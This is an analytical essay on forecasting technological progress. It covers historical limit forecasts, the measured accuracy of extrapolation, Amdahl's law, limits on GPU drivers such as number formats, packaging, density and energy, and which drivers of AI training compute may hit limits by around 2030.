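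The second study, published by Clayton Christensen in 1992, examined the components of disk drives. Henderson reports that Christensen found components repeatedly improving by more than anyone had expected, and concluded that the technology was too complex to forecast accurately. Christensen also described how a forecast can be self-fulfilling. If a firm believes a component is near its limit, it moves its engineers to the replacement. The component then stops improving at that firm, and the forecast looks correct to anyone who studies only that firm. Disk storage as a whole kept improving, with its price falling by about 44 percent a year over a 20-year record that other researchers later used.

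These cases are not a random sample. Henderson chose lithography because of its "unexpectedly long old age", and a component that failed on schedule would have been less interesting to study. The cases do show how a limit forecast goes wrong. The optics formula held throughout, but the experts applied it as if the practice of their time could not change. The leakage limit on voltage was different because it depended on temperature, not on the practice of the time. Robert Dennard's remark about betting against Moore's law fits lithography much better than it fits clock speed.

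Henderson's evidence therefore counts more against careless forecasts of single drivers than against tracking drivers separately. A forecaster in 1980 who had treated lens size, k and wavelength as separate drivers, and asked who might improve each one, would at least have seen room for improvement in two of them.

### How accurate is extrapolation?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 37,745 forecast errors across five methods. Two of the methods were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units made.

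For all five methods, the error followed roughly the same line:

√(size of the error, in powers of ten) ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

Cost forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because production also tends to grow exponentially, and when it does the two laws give the same forecast. This also makes each law a weak check on the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one was too optimistic, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount.

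Most of those technologies are chemicals and other slow improvers, and computing is harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for the error in a single series. They treat progress as a random walk, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. If K is the size of a typical yearly surprise and the forecaster has m years of changes to learn from, then

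variance of the error after τ years = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from surprises piling up. The second comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, and it takes over at long range. In real data a good year tends to follow a good year, which roughly doubles the variance. With that correction, their estimates imply the following for forecasts ten years ahead:

| Price series | Forecast fall in price over ten years | Typical error | Same error in years of progress |
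|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 90-fold | factor of 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Hard disks | 330-fold | factor of 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 | 7.3 |

An error of a factor of three makes the transistor forecast only about two years early or late on a 150-fold change. Few forecasts built from drivers have a comparable record. Farmer and Lafond add that breaks occurred in their data but did not overwhelm the forecasts. A likely reason is that many of these series had already been through several substitutions, so the failure of one part looks like an ordinary bad year in the total.

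Their sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. All of these series measure cost per unit. The price of a transistor can keep falling whether or not its clock gets faster, so the transistor series could not have shown the clock stall.

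Farmer and Lafond also describe a case in which one driver does limit the total. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and the inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no trend for 150 years. Even if all other costs fell to zero, the electricity would still cost 40 percent of what it does now, so its price could fall by a factor of 2.5 at most. Better efficiency would help only a little, because plants already turn about a third of the heat into electricity, and doubling that share would only halve the fuel cost. Buyers can switch to solar power, however, so this limit does not apply to electricity as a whole.

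### When no substitute is ready

Substitution needs an alternative that works and users who can exploit it. For extra cores the second requirement was the harder one. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, considered a job of fixed size in which a share p has to run one step after another. With n cores,

speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

John Gustafson later pointed out that many users with more cores do not repeat the same job faster but take on more data in the same time. Their gain is

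extra work = p + (1 − p) × n

With p at 10 percent, the two come out very differently:

| Cores | Same job, done faster | More data in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1× | 3.7× |
| 16 | 6.4× | 14.5× |
| 64 | 8.8× | 57.7× |
| 128 | 9.3× | 115.3× |

Going from 64 cores to 128 doubles the output of a search engine with plenty of queries to answer, but speeds up the fixed job by only 6 percent. That explains much of the split between the totals after 2004. Nintil notes that Chrome's JavaScript engine used a single thread, so more cores could not make a page load instantly. Some of the gains within a core will also run out, since branch prediction can't exceed 100 percent accuracy.

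A forecaster could have measured p before clock speeds stalled, by timing the programs people actually ran. If the users who matter mostly run jobs of fixed size with a large serial share, extra cores can't substitute for a faster clock, however cheap the cores become.

Another warning sign is a replacement that works in the laboratory but lacks the supporting technology it needs in a factory. Fabian Pease recalls that researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide with electron beams in 1960, and lines of 10 nanometres three years later. Yet after decades of spending, neither electron beams nor X-rays had displaced light from the factory. Electron beams were slow, and X-rays needed extremely powerful sources and fragile masks drawn at the same size as the final pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.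 By contrast, Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* reports that projection scanning, an earlier optical method, became dominant four years after its launch, once mask makers had refined their processes. If a driver has three years left and its replacement still lacks a usable mask or power source, the replacement will probably be late.

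Continued growth also depends on whether the alternative runs into the same limit. More cores got around the ceiling on clock frequency, but they still draw power, and an article in Communications of the ACM warns that heat will restrict how many a chip can usefully hold. Adding cores can therefore sustain growth only for a while. Money can also run short. The same article cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so the industry can keep improving the remaining drivers only while its sales grow enough to pay for new factories.

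None of these signs is enough to forecast a break unless the failing driver also faces a firm limit. In 1980 X-ray lithography was clearly not ready, but anyone who took that as a warning would have wrongly predicted a break in chip progress, because optical lithography could still improve a lot. In 2001 the limit on voltage was firmer, and designers could add cores, but most desktop programs could not use them. Those facts supported forecasting a break in single-thread performance and a much milder one in throughput.

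## Which driver of chip progress is likely to break next?

Much of the growth in throughput since the mid-2000s has come from graphics processors, or GPUs. Their thousands of small cores apply the same calculation to many numbers at once, which suits both video games and AI. Nvidia is the leading GPU designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. A GPU's throughput is also a product of several drivers, so a forecaster in 2026 faces much the same problem as one in 2001.

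### Ranking the drivers

The run-out calculation used for pipelining works for any driver:

years left = ln(remaining factor) / growth rate

A driver's remaining factor is how many times over it can still improve before it reaches its limit. To compare drivers, a forecaster gives each limit a range, draws a random value from each range and notes which driver runs out first. After thousands of such draws, the share in which a driver runs out first is its estimated chance of being the next to break. The forecaster then asks how much growth would be lost and whether another driver could make up for it.

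Three GPU drivers show how this works:

- Number format is the count and layout of bits that store each number in a calculation. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits in 2012 to 4 bits in 2024, according to the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. That is one halving every four years. The limit could be 4, 2 or 1 bits, and the example treats these as equally likely.
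- Silicon per package is the area of chips that a manufacturer joins into one unit. Engineers count it in reticles, the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once (about 860 square millimetres). TSMC (2026) makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 for 2028. The limit lies somewhere between 14 and about 80, which would cover a standard 300-millimetre wafer.
- Logic density is the number of transistors per unit area in circuits that calculate. TSMC's newest process has about 313 million per square millimetre, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. The gains in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) come to about 7 percent a year. The example allows for a further gain of between 2 and 20 times.

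| Driver | Latest value | Log growth per year | Remaining factor | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4 bits (2024) | 17% | 1, 2 or 4 | 2024, 2028 or 2032 |
| Silicon per package | 5.5 reticles (2026) | 47% | 2.5 to 15 | 2028 to late 2031 |
| Logic density | 313 million per mm² (end of 2025) | 7% | 2 to 20 | 2036 to 2069 |

Number formats run out first if the limit is 4 or 2 bits, and packages do if it is 1 bit. Formats therefore run out first in 67 percent of draws, packages in 33 percent and density in none.

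The result depends heavily on the weights. A forecaster who gave 1-bit numbers only a one-in-ten chance would have formats reaching their limit first in 90 percent of draws. Density looks safe here because it has already slowed down. If it still doubled every two years, the same room would run out between 2028 and 2034, and density would reach its limit first in about 9 percent of draws. The calculation finds drivers that are nearing a limit and have not yet slowed, so a forecaster has to look separately for those that have already broken.

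### Epoch AI's forecast of a halt

The research organisation Epoch AI made a forecast of this kind in 2022 and attached dates to it. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(performance) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(transistor size)

Performance here means 32-bit calculations per second. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, and transistor size halved every 4.8 years. Multiplying each growth rate by its coefficient shows that extra cores accounted for about 80 percent of performance growth and smaller transistors for the other 20 percent.

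The model limits both the size of transistors and the number needed per core. Transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, which is not much wider than a silicon atom. Once they stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until the cores become too simple to work well. GPUs in the data had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core. Epoch AI sampled 1,000 combinations of limits and trends, with most of the size limits below 3 nanometres. The median date for reaching the limit was 2030 for transistor size and 2033 for transistors per core. In these simulations, progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

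That period has not begun yet, but some of the model's assumptions have already failed. The model leaves out tensor cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers in a single instruction. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists Nvidia's H100 at 10¹⁵ calculations per second in a shortened version of the 32-bit format that runs on tensor cores. So a chip on sale in 2023 had already reached the top of the range where the model predicted progress would end. The H100's successor, the B200, reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers.

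*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 32-bit performance, including tensor cores, doubled every 1.67 years up to 2025. Epoch AI's figure for top GPUs was 2.69 years. The forecast may still be right for ordinary cores, but designers have moved much of the growth elsewhere.

The measure of transistor size is another weakness. Epoch AI used the manufacturers' names for their processes, such as "5 nanometres", while acknowledging that the term seems to be made up. IBM has since announced a process that it calls 0.7 nanometres, which is the model's floor for transistor size. According to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*, it fits 666 million transistors per square millimetre, only about twice as many as TSMC's current process. Transistors are still much larger than atoms, but someone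 who went by the names would conclude that they had reached that size.

Transistor size also adds little to the model's fit. The number of cores alone explained 93.6 percent of the variation in performance. Adding transistor size raised this to 95.0 percent, and adding clock speed instead raised it to 94.7 percent. Epoch AI chose cores and size because that pair scored best on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. It also argued that smaller transistors make room for more of them. But only about half of the GPUs had a recorded clock speed, so the scores for size and clock speed are based on different amounts of data.

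Epoch AI left out chip area on the grounds that the growing number of cores already accounted for it, partly because cores doubled every 2.70 years while transistor area halved only every 3.23 years. But if a transistor's length and width halve every 4.76 years, its area halves every 2.38 years. Transistors therefore shrank faster than cores multiplied, so this comparison gives no reason to ignore area. The B200 has since shown that area can matter, because it joins two chips that are each as large as a lithography machine can print.

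### The energy limit

Epoch AI's GPU model doesn't calculate heat, the constraint that stopped clock speeds. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated that limit separately. They split the energy of one calculation between transistors and wires:

E = Q × N(switches) + C × L × N(wires) × V²

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and N(switches) is the number of switches in a calculation. C is the wires' capacitance per unit of length, L is their average length, N(wires) is the number charged, and V is the supply voltage. Each quantity was given a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and values were sampled from all the ranges.

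The middle estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations per joule with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so there is about an even chance that improvement will end before it reaches 200-fold. Ho and colleagues put the likely range at 50- to 1,000-fold.

In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and power only every 15 years, so calculations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years. At that rate, counting from the H100's generation in 2022, a 200-fold gain would last until about 2034, a 50-fold gain until 2031 and a 1,000-fold gain until 2038. These dates are later than most of the dates for number formats. They may still be too early, because part of the past growth came from moving work to tensor cores, which designers can do only once.

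Voltage is the weakest part of the estimate. The middle of its range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.24 volts. Dally describes a small Nvidia test chip that ran at voltages from 1.05 down to 0.46. Going from the highest voltage to the lowest cuts switching energy by a factor of about 5, but it also slowed the clock from 1,760 MHz to 152 MHz. At 0.1 volts the problem would be much worse, because leakage changes about tenfold for every 100 millivolts, so a transistor would carry only about ten times as much current when on as when off.

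If 0.46 volts were the lowest practical voltage, the wires would use 3.5 times as much energy as at 0.24 volts. Where wires account for most of the energy, the remaining gain would fall from 200-fold to about 60-fold, and the date would move from 2034 to 2031. This shows how much the forecast depends on voltage, the driver that failed first last time, although one test chip does not establish a minimum voltage.

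### Density, memory cells and cost

TSMC began volume production of its N2 process at the end of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). N2's successor, A14, is due in 2028 with 23 percent more logic density. At the old pace of doubling every two years, density would have almost tripled in three years. A13, due in 2029, needs 6 percent less area than A14. TSMC designed A16 for AI and other heavy computing. It has slipped from 2026 to 2027 and makes chips 7 to 10 percent denser.

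So logic density has already broken from its trend, though gradually. As a side effect, heat has become less of a problem within each chip. TSMC expects A14 to use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed. Even with 1.23 times as many transistors per unit area, its power density would be about a tenth lower. That would be a change from recent generations. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a circuit from a 5-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process shrinks it by 36 percent but saves no power, so power density rises by more than half.

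The memory cells that make up a processor's caches, known as SRAM, have stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported a cell of 0.021 square micrometres for the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the same as for its 5-nanometre process. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives the same size for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, and for Intel's rival process.

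Whole blocks of this memory have still become a little denser. If cells of 0.021 square micrometres filled all the space, a square millimetre would hold 47.6 megabits, and the new blocks hold 38.1. Cells therefore fill about 80 percent of the space, so shrinking the supporting circuits can raise density by at most another 25 percent. Designers can instead bond a separate memory chip on top of a processor, as AMD does with some of its own (Lapedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*).

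Cost per transistor may have started to rise. *Defying Moore* reports that it fell 38 percent from 12 to 7 nanometres, 16 percent from 7 to 5 and only 4 percent from 5 to 3. SemiAnalysis estimates a fall of about 15 percent for the last step, but still calls it the weakest in more than 50 years. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and will cost about $11 on A16. These estimates come from a proprietary model, and Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact figures.

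Press reports of wafer prices are less conclusive. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims relays a price for N2 wafers that is 66 percent higher than for 3-nanometre wafers. At that price, transistor density would have to rise by 66 percent to keep the cost per transistor constant. PhoneArena relays a later report of an increase of only 10 to 20 percent, which a modest gain in density could offset. Neither report suggests a return to the steep falls in cost per transistor that earlier generations brought.

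### Does density have more room than its critics think?

Many in the industry are pessimistic about density. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl." People have wrongly predicted limits in lithography before, which is a reason to be careful with such judgements.

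Engineers have barely begun to build transistors on top of each other. IBM's new process stacks them, and IBM expects it to halve the area of logic circuits. TSMC has made stacked SRAM cells that are about 30 percent smaller than its current ones, so SRAM could start shrinking again after stalling. In a 2021 analysis cited by Epoch AI, Veedrac argues that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, though the higher figure depends on successfully stacking whole layers of circuits.

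TSMC also has a known improvement in reserve. Newer lithography machines have a larger numerical aperture and can print finer lines, but the company plans to reach 2029 without them because they are so expensive.

These arguments show that density is far from a physical limit, but not that it will grow quickly or that denser chips will be cheaper. At 7 percent a year, even the doubling that IBM has announced would take ten years. If stacked transistors reach factories on a normal schedule, the density trend could break upwards, and a forecaster should allow for that. But a laboratory process is weak evidence of when factories will use it, as the decades of work on X-ray lithography showed.

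### Larger packages and slower memory

Manufacturers are making up for slow density growth by putting more silicon in each package. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028 that would hold about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory, compared with the B200's two computing chips. It also plans a 40-reticle system on a single wafer for 2029. So far, more than 98 percent of its 5.5-reticle packages work.

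Heat could limit the number of chips in a package before wafer size does. An H100 has one computing chip and uses 700 watts. Ten such chips in one package would use 7 kilowatts. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that power per GPU has doubled only about every 15 years, so it would have to grow faster than that unless designers ran each chip much more slowly.

Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled what it would take to keep performance growing at its historical rate over the eight generations after 3 nanometres. Chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost 117 times as much to make. A chip that already fills a reticle would grow to about the size of a whole wafer. Yu and Wentzlaff found that liquid cooling could handle a limited number of stacked layers, so heat alone would not rule out such growth. Cost might rule it out, because each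 extra chip in a package costs about as much as the last one.

Chips also need data from memory, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than calculation speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the bandwidth of a GPU's main memory (how much data it can deliver per second) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The number of 16-bit calculations a chip can do for each byte it receives has doubled about every 2.5 years. Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Dally gives 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from main memory and about 3 for multiplying it, though these figures are for an older manufacturing process.

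*Defying Moore* gives a formula for how much this holds back a whole program. It divides running time into a share b that waits for memory, a share c that depends on the speed of calculation and a share d that depends on delays within the chip:

speedup = 1 / (b/s(b) + c/s(c) + d/s(d))

Each s is the speedup of that type of work. For large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, the shares are roughly 26, 64 and 10 percent. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres could speed up calculation 14.5-fold, from 6.7 times the density and a clock about 2.2 times as fast. Better transistors do nothing for memory bandwidth, so s(b) is 1. With a speedup of about 2.6 for delays, the result is

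1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Three generations at the pace of Moore's law would suggest a factor of 8. Even infinitely fast calculation would raise the result only to 1 / (0.26 + 0.10/2.6), or about 3.4, if bandwidth and delays stayed the same.

Nvidia has eased this problem partly by using numbers with fewer bits. The H100 receives 3.4 terabytes per second from memory and the B200 receives 8. At peak speed, the H100 does about 1,200 calculations per byte with 8-bit numbers, and the B200 does about 2,500 with 4-bit numbers. But a byte holds one 8-bit number or two 4-bit ones, so calculations per number rose only from about 1,200 to 1,250. When formats stop shrinking, chips will lose a source of growth in both calculation speed and effective memory bandwidth.

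### Number formats as a one-off driver

In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a thousandfold gain over a decade in the speed at which one GPU runs a trained AI model to four sources. His chart shows that speed rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. He credited number formats with a factor of about 16, complex instructions with 12.5, better manufacturing with 2.5 and sparsity, which means skipping zeros, with 2. These factors multiply to 1,000, close to the 1,015 given by the chart's endpoints.

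The following year Dally updated the list for the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion:

| Driver, 2012–2024 | Gain | Log growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32× | 28.9% | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 21.0% | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3× | 9.2% | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 5.8% | 8% |
| Chip area | 2× | 5.8% | 8% |
| **Total** | **4,800×** | **70.6%** | **100%** |

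Smaller formats save so much because a multiplier's size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. That matches the factor of 16 for the two halvings from 32 bits to 8. Dally counts only another factor of 2 for the third halving, from 8 bits to 4.

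Number formats can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 1. The two halvings would give a factor of 4 in total at the latest rate, or 16 at the earlier rate. Formats are therefore a one-off driver, like pipeline depth. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number 4 and a 1-bit number 2. To limit the loss of accuracy, Nvidia's researchers let each group of 16 to 64 numbers share a scaling factor. An 8-bit scaling factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit per number, which is an eighth of a 4-bit number but half of a 1-bit number. Latches similarly took up more of each cycle as pipeline stages got shorter.

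Without further gains from number formats, growth on Dally's measure would fall from 70.6 percent a year to 41.8, and the doubling time would lengthen from 1.0 years to 1.7. But a series that always uses 16-bit numbers would show no break. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further such gains implausible and prefer to measure each format separately, partly because mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

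The gains from complex instructions are nearly exhausted too. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is 95 percent of the total energy. Tensor cores do so much work per instruction that the overhead falls to 16 percent in the best case Dally lists. Eliminating it entirely would save only that remaining 16 percent.

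### Limits of specialised chips

Tensor cores are an example of specialisation, in which designers give up flexibility to make hardware more efficient at one type of work. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied how much of the progress in specialised chips comes from design. They used data on more than 2,600 processors and GPUs to estimate the gain that better and more numerous transistors alone would deliver, then divided each chip's actual gain by that estimate to get the return on design.

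Fuchs and Wentzlaff's clearest example is bitcoin-mining chips, which repeat a single calculation. Their performance per unit area rose 510-fold in about four years, but transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for design. The switch from ordinary processors to dedicated chips had brought an enormous one-time gain. For games on GPUs, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations, with a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6 coming from design. Design contributed more in chips that ran image-recognition networks, by a factor of up to 6, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute to the youth of the field.

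One study projected that graphics performance could rise only another 1.4 to 2.5 times. That forecast assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation of transistors, but manufacturers have since gone further. The study's broader conclusion, that specialised chips still depend on better transistors, does not rest on this assumption.

Dally's split credits manufacturing with only a factor of 3, which seems to contradict them, but that factor can't include all the extra transistors. By the estimates in *Defying Moore*, circuits shrank more than fivefold between 16 and 5 nanometres alone, and Dally's list starts at 28. Many of the extra transistors went into tensor cores, which Dally counts as complex instructions. Danowitz and colleagues' near-equal split between factory and design had the same problem. If density stopped growing, designers would lose much more than the 13 percent of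 growth that the table assigns to manufacturing.

Dally expects better formats, sparsity and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold in the 12 years to 2024, or tenfold every 3.9 years. At that pace, the tenfold gain he expects would be used up by about 2028. Number formats would also be due to halve in size again in 2028. The two dates are not independent, because both extend the same past pace and better formats are part of Dally's tenfold gain.

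Larger packages could hide the loss for a while. TSMC's plans imply 47 percent more silicon per package each year, which is more than the 29 percent that smaller formats used to contribute, so throughput per package could keep rising quickly until the early 2030s. But extra silicon uses more power and money, while smaller formats saved both. The next break is therefore most likely to appear first in calculations per joule and per dollar, around 2028, and only later in throughput per package. If Nvidia releases a 2-bit format by then that works for most AI models, the break could come as late as 2032.

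## What drives the growth of AI inputs, and which drivers are near a limit?

Chip performance is only one of the drivers of AI progress. A company that develops a language model trains it on large amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

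Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at peak speed they could have done about 10²⁶ operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates the actual total at 4 × 10²⁵, about 40 percent of the peak. Chips fall short of their peak largely because they wait for data and for each other.

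Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, allows for this with effective compute, as *GATE* (2025) explains:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles while training compute stays the same.

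### What limits the number of chips

A developer can use only as many chips as it can pay for, power and obtain:

number of chips = smallest of (budget / cost per chip, power supply / power per chip, chips on offer)

An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment. Llama's chips therefore cost about $480 million and needed 27 megawatts.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that if developers had to build and run gas power plants for all their H100s, hardware costs would rise by only about 20 percent. But chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years, while their performance per watt doubles only every three. Over six years, the first grows 8 times and the second 4 times, so a dollar's worth of chips needs twice as much power. By 2030, power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. Delays are a bigger obstacle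 than cost. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines take about ten, and new American power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

Spending has been the largest source of growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold. This implies that compute per dollar has grown 1.43-fold a year (5 / 3.5), close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.49 for chips since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth. This split counts longer training runs as spending, because they occupy the chips for longer.

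### Epoch AI's split of training compute

To separate chips from training time, Epoch AI took models that ranked in the top ten by training compute and fitted an exponential trend to each driver from 2018 on. It repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

| Driver | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log growth per year | Share of the three |
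|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 52% | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 43% | 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 34% | 27% |
| **Product of the three** | **3.65×** | | **129%** | |
| **Training compute, measured directly** | **4.17×** | **3.74 to 4.62** | **143%** | |

The product falls well short of the direct measurement, by more than rounding can explain. Epoch AI is missing some figures for many models, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Among models with data on all three drivers, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which does not differ significantly from 4.17.

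The table also leaves out the share of peak performance that chips achieve. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, in which this share grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Including this growth would raise the product from 3.65 to 4.0. The share cannot exceed 100 percent. At a factor of 1.1 a year, going from Llama's 40 percent to 100 would take ln(2.5)/ln(1.1), or about ten years, but practical systems will stop well before 100.

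The ranges for chips and training time overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. The number of chips mattered more among the top five models, where its share was 48 percent. But under any of these estimates, a substantial part of the growth came from running the chips for longer.

### Training time as a one-off driver

A developer could in principle train one model for five years, but it would finish with five-year-old chips and methods, and a competitor that started later could overtake it.

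A simple model gives the best length. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Each year it waits before starting, its available chips, algorithms and budget improve at a combined continuous rate g, but it has less time left to train. If it cannot upgrade during the run, a run of length t delivers effective compute in proportion to

t × exp(−g × t)

This is largest when t = 1/g. The table uses the growth rates above and the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

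| What improves while the developer waits | Combined factor per year | Best length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| The same, and algorithms | 4.0 | 9 months |
| The same, and the number of chips | 6.7 | 6 months |

Epoch AI's analysis gives a similar limit of six months in its most aggressive scenario. A training run longer than a year makes sense only if progress elsewhere slows a lot. Training time is therefore a one-off driver, like pipeline depth.

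Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when longer training runs will stop adding to compute growth. Since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown 4.8-fold a year, based on data for 42 models. The compute their chips could have supplied in a full year has grown only 3.2-fold a year, based on the 19 models with enough data. Actual compute is therefore catching up by a factor of 1.5 a year (4.8 / 3.2), and the two will meet in March 2029 if both trends continue.

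Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that date is February 2028 to November 2030 in the analysis but 2026 to 2036 in the overview. If the gap closes by a factor of 1.5 a year, halving the assumed limit brings the date forward by ln(2)/ln(1.5), or 1.7 years.

| Longest worthwhile run | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 6 months | mid-2027 |
| 1 year | March 2029 |
| 3 years | 2031 |

Growth in training time could also slow before it reaches the limit, because companies want to release new models often. However, growth has been slower over the longer period since 2010, with the training time of notable models rising by only 20 percent a year. At that rate, runs would take until about 2033 to grow from Llama's 72 days in 2024 to a full year.

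The loss would be large. Without a 1.5-fold yearly contribution from training time, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to 2.8-fold:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs keep getting longer | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Run length stays fixed | 2.8× | 8.1 months | 170× |

To make up for the loss, developers would have to increase their number of chips about 2.6-fold a year, up from 1.7-fold. They could build larger sites or spread a run across several, as the developers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 did. But Epoch AI found that the computing power used for leading training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia computing power (2.3-fold). If it grew any faster, each run would need a rising share of the world's chips.

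Such a rise could continue for some years. Suppose a developer uses 5 percent of the world's AI computing power for one run, the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the developer needs 4.2-fold growth a year for its runs. It would need all of the world's capacity after ln(20)/ln(4.2/2.5), or about six years. Other users would outbid it long before then.

### Four limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

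| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip supply | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |
| **All four together** | **about 2 × 10²⁹** |

The earlier ranking of chip drivers is meant to identify the one that runs out first. Epoch AI instead fixed the year and compared four limits on growth in that year. Its model draws values for each input from a range, calculates the four limits and keeps the lowest.

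The smallest of several uncertain limits tends to be lower than any one of them alone. If four independent limits each had an even chance of allowing a training run of a given size, the chance that all four would allow it would be 1 in 16. Epoch AI's limits are correlated, however, which makes it more likely that they all turn out high or all turn out low. For example, Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, because the same investment would pay for both.

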